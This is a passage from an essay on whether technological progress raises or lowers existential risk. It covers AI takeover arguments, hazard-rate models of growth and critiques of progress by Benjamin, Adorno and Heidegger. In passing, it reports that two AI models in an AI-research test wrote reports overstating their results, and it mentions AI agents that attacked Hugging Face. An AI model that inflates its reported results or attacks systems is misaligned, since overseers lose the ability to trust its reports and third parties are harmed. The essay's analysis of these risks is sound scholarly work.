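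Physical limits are the weakest obstacle to the kind of system Carlsmith has in mind. He notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, and that a supercomputer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. AI capabilities could therefore far exceed ours even if they eventually stop growing.

### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 changes

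Thorstad welcomes arguments that avoid the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks they face new difficulties. If powerful AI arrives slowly, people have more time to respond, and today's safety research may have little to do with the systems that eventually matter. The view that those systems are far off has become much harder to sustain. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best AI score on its hardest tier was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

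Recent results in mathematics show that a great deal of additional effort can overcome diminishing returns for a while, but not that the returns have stopped diminishing. People had been working on the field's famous problems for decades, yet *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. But Thorstad's claim that good ideas get harder to find is about how much we get from a fixed amount of research, and the amount has grown enormously. For example, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

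The results most relevant to self-improvement are about AI research itself. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

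These figures are consistent with Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Even if such tasks made up all of AI research and the agents did their share instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research could be at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. In March the limit would have been 1.3. But the limit rises steeply as the agents' share approaches 100%. It would be 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so a bottleneck could last for years and then give way quite suddenly.

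In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already had information about the method, so their results are less informative. An intelligence explosion would need AI to make discoveries like this repeatedly, so Epoch's result is a better reason to doubt one than any general claim that good ideas are being fished out.

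Slower chip development no longer looks like such a strong limit. Under Moore's law, a doubling every two years means growth of about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, far faster than chips improving at that rate could explain. But this doesn't show that the fall can continue through many more orders of magnitude, as the singularity hypothesis requires.

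Thorstad's other challenge to Carlsmith also remains, which is that a system that can hack, persuade and raise money may do terrible damage without being able to disempower everyone permanently. Thorstad notes that even firing every existing nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith can reply that AI systems could disempower humanity without any single system taking over the world, just as chimpanzees are powerless though no single human rules them. But he gives permanent disempowerment only a 40% chance if all the earlier premises of his argument are true, and capability benchmarks provide little evidence about whether that number is right.

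### Adoption and gradual catastrophe

A system can pass every benchmark and still have little power if people don't use it for anything important. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on this point. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, with the slowest adoption where mistakes are most dangerous. They also doubt that organisations would hand important decisions to a system that hadn't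 first proved reliable in less important ones.

Some evidence fits this. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. But adoption is much faster inside the companies that make AI. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of it a day at list prices, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms may do little to slow AI research. Slow adoption also protects us best from systems that need people to give them power, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone there to adopt them.

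Widespread adoption of AI could also be dangerous without superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual scenario *decisive*, because a single very powerful system abruptly causes the catastrophe. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller harms from different AI systems gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

In her example, set in 2040, no single AI system is a threat to humanity. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

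This accumulative scenario depends on progress in a different way. If AI research stopped tomorrow, the paperclip-making superintelligence of the decisive scenario would never arrive, but existing systems could still spread into banks, armies and power grids. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share their findings, as financial regulators do.

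The hardest thing for her to explain is why the collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by saying that today's world is so interconnected that a crisis in one region spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues still treat technology as the driving force. Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. Both accounts contain plenty of feedback, but Jedlička says all of it makes matters worse. People in these accounts lose their jobs and privacy and hardly fight back.

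Jedlička describes several social processes that could change the course of events. Beliefs about AI can matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank. Workers who blame AI for lost jobs can organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. Early decisions can be hard to undo, and Europe, China and the United States may diverge because their institutions differ. Some people will become attached to AI companions, while others will resent being told what to do by a machine. He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", in which the expectation of superintelligence alone causes enough upheaval to redirect or stop AI development.

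The correction is useful, but not all of his examples suggest that we are safer. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and leave the existing order stronger. He also says that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anything interrupted them. His mechanisms widen the range of possible futures, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so we can't use them to judge whether Carlsmith's 40% figure for permanent disempowerment should be higher or lower.

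### Trends and stories

A measured trend and a story about where history is going can both lead people to expect more powerful AI, but only the trend lets them find out if they were wrong. Thorstad mentions a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of the time to an infinite world population in 2026. The model was badly wrong, as anyone could see once growth slowed. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers should live to see his claims confirmed or refuted.

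Someone who believes that machines are destined to succeed humanity, but sets no date for it, can treat a year of slow progress as a pause and a year of fast progress as confirmation. Bareis and colleagues found an "almost messianic confidence" in some of the papers they studied, which treated conscious machines as a matter of time. Sceptics can protect their belief in the same way, by calling each new ability normal after it arrives.

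Even with a good measurement, a forecast needs a further assumption about how progress will continue. OpenAI's agents went from 23% of those research tasks in March 2026 to 46% in October. A straight line through the two figures reaches 69% in May 2027, while another doubling by then would give 92%. Both forecasts fit the evidence so far, and OpenAI can find out which is closer by repeating the measurement in May.

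## Is further technological progress needed for safety?

Someone who sees no value in technological progress for its own sake may still want more of it as a way out of danger. We already have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses, and we may not survive them indefinitely without better defences. If so, the advice to keep developing technology follows from a wish to survive and some facts about risk, without assuming a progress narrative. But the advice is good only if stopping is more dangerous than continuing, which depends on what people have already built when they stop.

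### A rocket in mid-air

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in flight. A rocket can last a long time on the launch pad and even longer in space, but in mid-air it will soon run out of fuel. If it slows to a hover, it will stay in one place for longer and then crash. Bostrom thinks it should burn fuel faster for a while to escape Earth's gravity. Similarly, he wants humanity to look for a path that ends somewhere safe instead of trying to make its present condition last.

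He doesn't conclude that faster is always better. Engineers can work out how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but he says nobody has solved the problem of minimising existential risk.

Bostrom's analogy compares hovering with escaping but leaves out landing. A critic of progress would ask whether humanity could land by giving up the technologies that endanger it.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill expects falling birth rates to slow technological development. He fears that a stagnant civilization could get stuck at a dangerous level of technology, unable to develop the defences it needs. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critical review of the book in The New Republic, notes that other longtermists find stagnation just as terrifying. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more bluntly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*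 that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

### Would a mature civilization be safe?

Further technological progress can only get us out of danger if the world it leads to is safe. Bostrom thinks the risk of ruin after technological maturity might be low, partly because humanity would live in many self-sustaining space colonies, so a disaster confined to one planet could not kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but a hostile AI or a self-replicating machine could travel wherever people can. The colonies might also fight each other. Bostrom describes futures in which humanity splits into competing factions or wastes cosmic resources in a race to colonise space. He thinks the main remaining danger might be intelligent extraterrestrial adversaries, but spreading through space could make us more likely to meet them.

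He also expects fewer dangerous technologies to remain undiscovered, which lowers the risk from new inventions but not from existing ones. A mature civilization could still quickly build nearly every feasible weapon.

His other reason is foresight. A mature civilization would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so it could see dangers coming and plan for them. Bostrom concedes that foresight is useless when no effective action is available, though he thinks such a civilization could act against a wide range of risks. But rivals in an arms race can all foresee its result and still be unable to stop it.

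Bostrom's answer to the problem of rivalry depends partly on how he classifies failures. If a mature civilization needs global coordination to avoid decay, then one that lacks it is already a "flawed realization", and any civilization that has avoided flawed realization must be able to coordinate. Later ruin looks unlikely because he has already counted many of the failures as flawed realizations. Someone deciding whether to pursue further technological progress needs to know the chance that either kind of failure occurs.

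### Risk per year

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, express the case against stagnation as a formula. Their *hazard rate*, δ, is the chance per unit of time that people cause an existential catastrophe, given that they haven't caused one yet. If X is the hazard added up over all future years, the chance of never having such a catastrophe is

S = e^(−X).

If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain. Long-term survival is therefore possible only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

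In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Writing Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances, they get

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

X is the sum, over all levels of technology, of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens the time at every level without changing the hazard there, so it can never increase X. If technology stops advancing for good, the hazard stays the same forever and X is infinite.

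Suppose a band of technology levels carries a 0.1% risk per year. This figure is an assumption; Bostrom notes that the Stern Review on climate change used it for the risk of extinction when calculating a discount rate. Suppose too that the only risk below and above the band is natural, at 1 in 870,000 per year, the upper bound that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. The table shows the total chance of disaster.

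| Course | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the band in 100 years | 9.5% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Cross the band in 50 years | 4.9% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Stay in the band | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| Stop below the band | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Stopping below the band is the safest course in every column, though someone already in the band should cross it quickly. The case for progress therefore depends on whether we are already in the band and unable to go back.

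Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower, but they argue that we would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century, and that enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. This assumes that technology would advance again. If it stayed at the 1924 level, people would face only the 1924 hazard. Catastrophe is still certain eventually in their model, because every level of technology carries some human-made risk, but they accept that the expected wait could be arbitrarily long at a low enough level.

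*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay replying to Bostrom's urn argument, gives another reason for faster progress. Many dangerous technologies have antidotes, such as better vaccines against engineered viruses. Suppose a danger will appear in 10 years and its antidote in 30, with a 1% risk in each year between. The total risk is 18%. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to 10 years and the risk to just under 10%. But the argument requires an antidote for every danger, and the essay supports that claim partly by assuming that technological maturity is stable, which is the point in dispute.

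### Paying for safety

Nothing in the simplest model gives us a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. They add a safety term, x, which is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest to reduce risk, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard becomes

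δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α determines how fast technology raises the hazard, and β determines how much sacrifice lowers it. Consumption is A × x.

In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all of the gain, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their consumption constant, x falls by half and the hazard halves, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. A society can therefore become safer without getting poorer if β is greater than α.

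People have more reason to make this choice as they get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks so quickly that even unlimited wealth would give people a limited amount of well-being.

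Their simulation starts with a hazard of 0.1% a year today and technology growing at 2% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe forever. If technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years, that chance rises by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain for a decade of progress. They chose several of the values for illustration, so these results aren't forecasts.

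A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* questions whether we should hurry if we are still well short of the peak in risk. In the model we should, because everyone must eventually pass the peak. But the objection is good if people can stop before reaching it.

Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 model for making consumption the source of the danger. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology instead. The 2024 version of the model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which it says meets his criticism.

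Rivalry is harder to deal with. A participant in another discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, notes that fear of conquest can make states spend money on dangerous weapons however rich they are. Competing companies may act just as dangerously. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a technology race in which stopping doesn't remove the risk already created. A severe but constant hazard can't stop the race, because the firms face it whether they continue or not. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level even prolongs the race, because the firms then have less of a future to lose. In the Kuznets model, by contrast, a planner cares about the whole society's future and can act for everyone.

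People also have to keep control of decisions about safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an advanced AI whose values become fixed before anyone realises that consumption increases existential risk. That AI might underestimate the danger and never spend money to reduce it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of progress that goes wrong, in which safety measures improve over time regardless of technology. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk adds up to 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster technological growth can therefore make disaster certain if safety measures don't speed up with it.

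### Risk per discovery

Some dangers come from making a discovery rather than from living with it afterwards. An experiment on a virus may go wrong, or a new AI system may prove uncontrollable as soon as someone switches it on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *transition risk*, as opposed to the *state risk* of remaining at a dangerous level of technology.

Suppose that humanity is going to make 100 discoveries, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

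1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%,

whether the discoveries take 50 years or 1,000. Stopping after 50 of them lowers it to 4.9%, and making none of them lowers it to zero. A participant in a discussion called *existential risk and economic growth 1* made the same objection using Bostrom's urn. Faster growth means drawing the same balls sooner, with the same chance of a black one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other cases by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ controls how much speed raises the hazard. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the time, so the total risk stays at 9.5%. If ζ is 0.5, perhaps because one monitoring programme can cover several experiments at once, the total falls to 6.8%. If ζ is 2, because simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, it rises to 18%. These figures assume that policy stays the same, but people may respond to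 faster progress with greater caution, which can make speed safer.

The economist Charles Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, uses a "Russian roulette" model in which research usually makes people richer but has a small chance, π, of killing them. If a successful discovery raises consumption by a fraction ḡ, research is worthwhile approximately when

ḡ > (π/(1 − π)) × v,

where v is the value of a period of life divided by consumption. On common assumptions, v rises as people get richer, until even a tiny risk is no longer worth taking. They then stop. In an earlier draft, Jones (2010) adds that if the risk is existential, a society that has been lucky up to that point goes on forever.

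In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies similar reasoning to an AI that raises growth to 10% a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and it is best to use the AI until that ratio reaches 10%/1% = 10. Under one standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value, this takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. If extra consumption loses value more slowly, it takes 40 years and the total risk is one in three. If the annual risk is 2%, it is best to stop at once under either assumption. Jones stresses that the risk figures are made up, and notes that waiting may be better if safety research can reduce the danger.

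In these models, stopping progress is perfectly safe, so further progress makes people richer but less safe. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that stopping isn't safe if any risky technology already exists. They find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

The safest rate of technological progress need not be the highest possible. Suppose that crossing a dangerous band takes 100 years at today's pace. Existing technology adds a state risk of 0.05% a year. New experiments add another 0.05% a year at today's pace, and this part grows with the square of the pace. The total risk over the crossing is then 9.5%. At twice the pace, the crossing takes 50 years at 0.25% a year, and at half the pace it takes 200 years at 0.0625% a year. The total risk is 11.8% in both cases. *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage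 from the newer paper saying that the safest rate can be finite in cases like this, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Recent models of AI development combine both kinds of risk. In one scenario from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and state risk makes up half of the cumulative hazard. If developers spent twice as long at every level and learned nothing, the chance would rise to 87.5%. If safety researchers used the extra time to halve every hazard, the chance would fall to about 65%. How people use the time therefore matters as much as how much they have. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that a slower rollout gives people time to find out whether a technology is harmful.

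In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause in AI development ends the risk from new jumps in capability, while the risk from existing systems continues but shrinks as safety knowledge grows. Survival may require progress in safety knowledge but not more capable AI.

### Stopping somewhere safer

The best argument that we could safely stop technological progress is that nature is not very dangerous. The table gives the main estimates of natural extinction risk in the same units, though Ord's figure covers all natural existential risk, not just extinction.

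| Estimate | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, almost certain bound | Below 1 in 14,000 | Below 0.7% |
| Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, likely bound | Below 1 in 87,000 | Below 0.11% |
| Tighter bound from the same study, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Below 1 in 870,000 | Below 0.011% |
| Ord | About 1 in a million | 0.01% |

The Stern Review's 0.1% is per year and Ord's 0.01% is per century, so the Stern Review's figure is about a thousand times higher.

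If natural hazards have a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending a society each year, a society with no human-made risks has about a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 32% chance of lasting a million. Natural hazards therefore give us little reason to hurry technological progress. Not every defence requires further progress, either. Bostrom says that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids.

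Some environmentalists think growth itself is the danger. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, used computer simulations in which population and industry kept growing on a finite planet until they overshot its limits and collapsed. Advocates of degrowth want rich countries to plan a reduction in their use of energy and materials. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* attacks both growth and the longtermist vision of the far future, which it dismisses as fanciful.

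Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula gives degrowth more support than their conclusions suggest. They also write the hazard in terms of consumption, C, as

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β.

With β at 2, halving consumption without changing the technology cuts the hazard to a quarter. A risk of 0.1% a year falls to 0.025%, and the cumulative risk over 1,000 years falls from 63% to 22%. They reject degrowth only where consumption would have to fall to zero, which they say would destroy civilization by other means. But if consumption and technology then stay fixed, so does the hazard, and disaster still comes eventually. Degrowth also works better against some dangers than others. Burning half as much coal directly reduces the harm, but a country could halve its economy and keep all its missiles, and a laboratory needs few resources to make a virus.

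Cutting back on a particular technology may therefore improve safety more than shrinking the whole economy. States have dismantled most of their Cold War nuclear warheads, for example. But they still know how to make them, and Bostrom worries that someone will discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and that people can't be made to forget it. A world government strong enough to suppress all dangerous knowledge could itself become a permanent tyranny.

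Suppose that disarmament and tighter controls lowered the risk in the dangerous band from 0.1% to 0.01% a year. Staying in the band for 1,000 years would then carry a 9.5% risk, the same as crossing it in 100 years at 0.1%. Staying is safer over shorter periods, and crossing is safer over longer ones if the far side is nearly free of risk. Someone who dislikes high technology could accept this calculation and reluctantly favour crossing, while a transhumanist could favour a long delay. Both would need to find out where today's risk comes from, how much of it people can remove, and whether later technologies would add more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes the choice between faster and slower AI research as "a question about the hazard functions and safety productivity, not about preferences". But the safest plan for the next 500 years may not be the safest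 for the next million, so people's preferences about how long humanity should last still matter.

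## What is the critical theorists' objection to the idea of progress?

Critical theorists object to the belief, held by many Enlightenment thinkers, that humanity as a whole is improving and that growing knowledge will make people freer and better as well as richer. This idea is much broader than progress in models of existential risk, which usually means a rising level of technology, and modellers ask whether it makes us safer. *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) traces modern futurism back to the Enlightenment belief and mentions Sebastian Mercier's *L'An 2440*, a 1771 novel that was one of the first utopias set in the future.

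Critical theory began at the Institute for Social Research, founded in Frankfurt in 1923. Its best-known members fled Germany after the Nazis took power, and they wanted to know how this could have happened in one of the most technically advanced countries in the world.

### Catastrophe as the normal course of things

The critic Walter Benjamin wrote his theses on history in early 1940 and died that September while fleeing the Nazis. The most famous passage in *On the Concept of History & Paralipomena*, which prints the theses with some of his drafts, describes an angel in a drawing by Paul Klee. The angel faces the past and sees a single catastrophe that keeps piling up wreckage, where we see a chain of events. He would like to stop and repair the damage, but a storm drives him backwards into the future. Benjamin says this storm is "what we call progress."

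Benjamin treats catastrophe as part of the normal course of history, not as an accident that interrupts progress. He says that for oppressed people the "state of emergency" is the rule. He criticized people who were amazed that fascism was "still" possible in the twentieth century, because they assumed that historical progress would have ended such things. The New Polis connects this with his remark that the concept of progress "has to be based on the idea of catastrophe". On its reading, the catastrophe is that things go on as they are, so Benjamin rejected the idea that risks are the collateral damage of progress.

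Bostrom also thinks that going on as we are would be a catastrophe if it meant permanent stagnation. He fears that technology will stop advancing, whereas Benjamin fears that oppression will continue. By Benjamin's standard, a just society whose technology never advanced might be the end of a catastrophe.

Benjamin was writing mainly against the German Social Democrats. He thought they made three assumptions about progress: that humankind itself improves and not only its knowledge and abilities, that the improvement has no limit, and that it is inevitable. Existential risk researchers can't assume progress is inevitable, since they think humanity could die out this century. They come closer to the first assumption when they write about humankind's "career", as if the species were a single person.

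According to Benjamin, the three assumptions share a picture of time as an empty line along which history moves forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Walter Benjamin* explains why he thought this picture makes people passive. If a classless society lies further along the line, socialists can simply wait for it. Benjamin believed that nothing had corrupted German workers so much as the idea that they were moving with the current. They took technological development for the current, so they noticed the growing mastery of nature but not the decline of their society.

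Benjamin gives little evidence for this causal claim. The German Communists rejected gradual reform and also failed to stop Hitler. Mass unemployment and the bitter split between the Communists and the Social Democrats are obvious rival explanations. Benjamin may still be right that confidence in the future made some people slow to resist.

None of this made Benjamin an opponent of technology. He distinguished technology that tries to master nature from technology that aims at an interplay between nature and humanity. In the theses he even speaks well of Charles Fourier, a utopian who expected cooperative labour to give the Earth four moons and take the salt out of the sea. Benjamin wanted to stop the course of events. Marx had called revolutions the locomotive of world history, but Benjamin suggests in a draft that they may instead be the passengers' attempt to pull the emergency brake.

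### From mastering nature to mastering people

Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in exile between 1939 and 1944. By "enlightenment" they mean the advance of thought in general, whose aim has always been to free people from fear and make them masters. They set out to explain why, despite this aim, "the wholly enlightened earth is radiant with triumphant calamity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno* gives the main steps of their argument.

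Horkheimer and Adorno's account begins with early people's fear of a nature they couldn't control. People first tried to influence nature by imitating it in magic. Later they offered the gods sacrifices, and might give a deer in place of a daughter. This substitution already treats one life as exchangeable for another, which is a step towards abstract thought. Science goes much further, treating each particular thing as an instance of a general law so that people can predict and use it. That frees them from the gods, but a world in which every event repeats a law can look as fated as the world of myth did. Horkheimer and Adorno therefore say that myth is already enlightenment and that enlightenment turns back into myth.

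The control then extends to people. Their main example is Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his rowers to stop up their ears and binds himself to the mast. The ship gets through, but the rowers hear nothing and simply work, while Odysseus hears the song and can't act on it. He has had to control other people and himself to escape a danger in nature.

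Horkheimer and Adorno think people eventually become so good at finding efficient means that they forget what the means were for. In modern industry and bureaucracy, they think, producing and administering become ends in themselves.

A Greek epic can't show that control over nature leads to control over people. Control over nature sometimes has this effect, since somebody has to organise the labour that builds a dam, and a country with better ships can conquer one without them. But a vaccine controls a virus and leaves the patient freer than before. O'Connor (2008) notes in *Adorno* that critics, including Jürgen Habermas, have said the argument overreaches and treats one historical kind of self as if it were eternal.

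It is hard to deny the more modest claim that each increase in control over nature gives somebody new means of controlling other people, with no guarantee that they will use those means well. Bostrom also accepts that more technology can do harm. Horkheimer and Adorno still think a free society is impossible without reason, and they hope people can use reason to examine its own part in domination. In *Whose Survival?*, Højme (2019) uses their argument to criticize Bostrom's transhumanism.

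### From the slingshot to the megaton bomb

German idealist philosophers, above all Hegel, wrote "universal history", a single story of humanity maturing across all periods. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), Adorno denies that history as a whole has made people more humane. The only universal history he recognises runs "from the slingshot to the megaton bomb" (translation in The Charnel-House's *History and the bomb*, 2014).

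Adorno didn't believe that everything gets worse, though the line sounds that way on its own. *Antinomies of Progress* (Rensmann 2024) quotes a 1962 lecture in which he acknowledges real progress from slavery to formal freedom, and from deprivation to "provisions against epidemics and famine". He objected that people mistake better techniques and greater mastery of nature for the improvement of humanity.

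In his lectures of 1964 and 1965, Adorno said that progress today means "simply the prevention and avoidance of total catastrophe". *Der Fortschritt der Kritischen Theorie* describes this as a minimal idea of progress, which requires only that humanity avoid destroying itself and end hunger and fear.

That sounds much like the aim of existential risk research, but Bostrom and Ord start from a humanity that already exists and has a potential to lose. Adorno denies that humanity yet exists in the relevant sense, because people have no way of acting together as a species. Progress would mean creating such a humanity, and he thought only a self-conscious "global subject" could prevent the worst. His idea of catastrophe is also wider, since it includes the murder of millions in the Holocaust, which did not threaten the survival of the species.

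He also wrote surprisingly little about nuclear war. In *How the World Really Ends*, Berlin thinks this silence was wise, because phrases like "the nuclear age" make a catastrophe seem like fate and distract from the everyday processes that could lead to it.

Adorno's view shows that someone can put preventing catastrophe first without believing that history has been a story of progress. It is less clear that he avoids assuming that history has any direction.

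Part of the slingshot line describes only a trend. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the largest bomb exploded, in a Soviet test in 1961, had the force of about 50 million tons. Nobody has exploded a bigger one since. The trend has a direction, but it doesn't require a law of history, and it can stop.

Adorno finds the unity of history in the control of nature, which grows into rule over people and finally over their inner lives. O'Connor points out that this fits badly with Adorno's conviction that historical periods differ too much to form a single line. Athenian democracy, for example, was not an early version of ours, and parts of it would appal us. But if every period belongs to the growth of domination, the periods do form a single line, and Adorno has written a universal history of decline.

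O'Connor considers some defences. Adorno told historians to look for whatever had fallen by the wayside, and he attacked Oswald Spengler for treating the decay of civilizations as a kind of plant growth. O'Connor still concludes that the story of domination overrides the differences between periods. Feely offers a more favourable reading, in which society keeps drawing many separate histories into one. History's direction would then result from an unfinished process that could still turn out differently.

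Adorno needs history to have had a direction so far, but he can't think the end is certain, or there would be no point in telling people to prevent it. Like believers in progress, who pick out medicine and law, he has to select his examples, and he picks out weapons and death camps. Rensmann extends the line "from the slingshot to TikTok", which shows how easily such a story can absorb any new technology, although he also warns against seeing technology only as decline.

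### The world as a stock of resources

Martin Heidegger's essay *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) contains the other classic objection to the modern wish for control, though Heidegger was not a critical theorist and Adorno was one of his fiercest opponents. Heidegger thinks technology is more a way of seeing than a collection of tools. A windmill turns when the wind blows, but a mining company looks at land and sees a coal deposit. A power company looks at the Rhine and sees water pressure, and the holiday industry sees even the river's beauty as something to sell.

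Heidegger calls things seen in this way "standing-reserve", meaning a stock ready for use, and calls this way of seeing "enframing". Enframing eventually extends to people too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. He thinks the main danger is that we might forget there is any other way to see the world, rather than that machines might kill us.

Hecker (2018) argues in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* that existential risk research shares this outlook. In Hecker's view, the field turns humanity's future into "a technological optimisation problem". Its researchers judge possible futures by what technology could achieve, so technology comes to look like humanity's destiny.

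Bostrom's definition of technological maturity, with its near-maximal productivity and control over nature, supports Heidegger's thesis very well. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) opens with suns that heat empty rooms and energy that disappears unused into black holes, which is a waste only if we already think of stars as resources.

Heidegger's objection would still apply if a mature civilization chose to leave the stars alone. His example is an airliner on a runway, which is standing-reserve because it is ready to fly, whether or not it takes off. A galaxy that people could use whenever they liked would be standing-reserve too.

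The thesis fits the fear of extinction less well. Villagers who ask a geologist whether their volcano is about to erupt aren't treating the mountain as a stock of anything. Hecker, who describes existential risk research as a kind of technological behaviour, could reply that measuring and managing dangers is already part of the technological outlook. But then nearly all planning would be part of it too, including a plan to keep a forest wild. The thesis would no longer distinguish researchers who want the greatest possible control over nature from those who want to leave some technologies uninvented.

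A narrow outlook doesn't necessarily make a particular estimate wrong, so the geologist may still be right about the volcano. Heidegger's warning bears more on values, since people who see the world as a stock of resources may fail to notice losses that don't reduce the stock. His ranking of the dangers is harder to accept, because survivors might rediscover a forgotten way of seeing, which would be impossible if everyone had died.

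### Progress as a record and progress as a goal

Two living philosophers in the Frankfurt tradition disagree about how much of the idea of progress to keep. In *The End of Progress* (2016), Amy Allen argues against progress as a record, the claim that we have improved on the past, but keeps progress as a goal, the hope of making society more just.

Allen's main targets are Habermas and Axel Honneth, later members of the Frankfurt School. Both want to justify modern ideals such as equal freedom without appealing to God or timeless reason, partly by arguing that modern societies arrived at these ideals through a long process of learning. Allen objects that this makes modern Europe the judge of its own progress and places other societies at an earlier stage of the same development.

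Colonial governments could use the idea of progress to present conquest as help for people who had supposedly fallen behind. John Stuart Mill, who had spent his career at the East India Company, wrote in 1859 that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the aim was to improve them.

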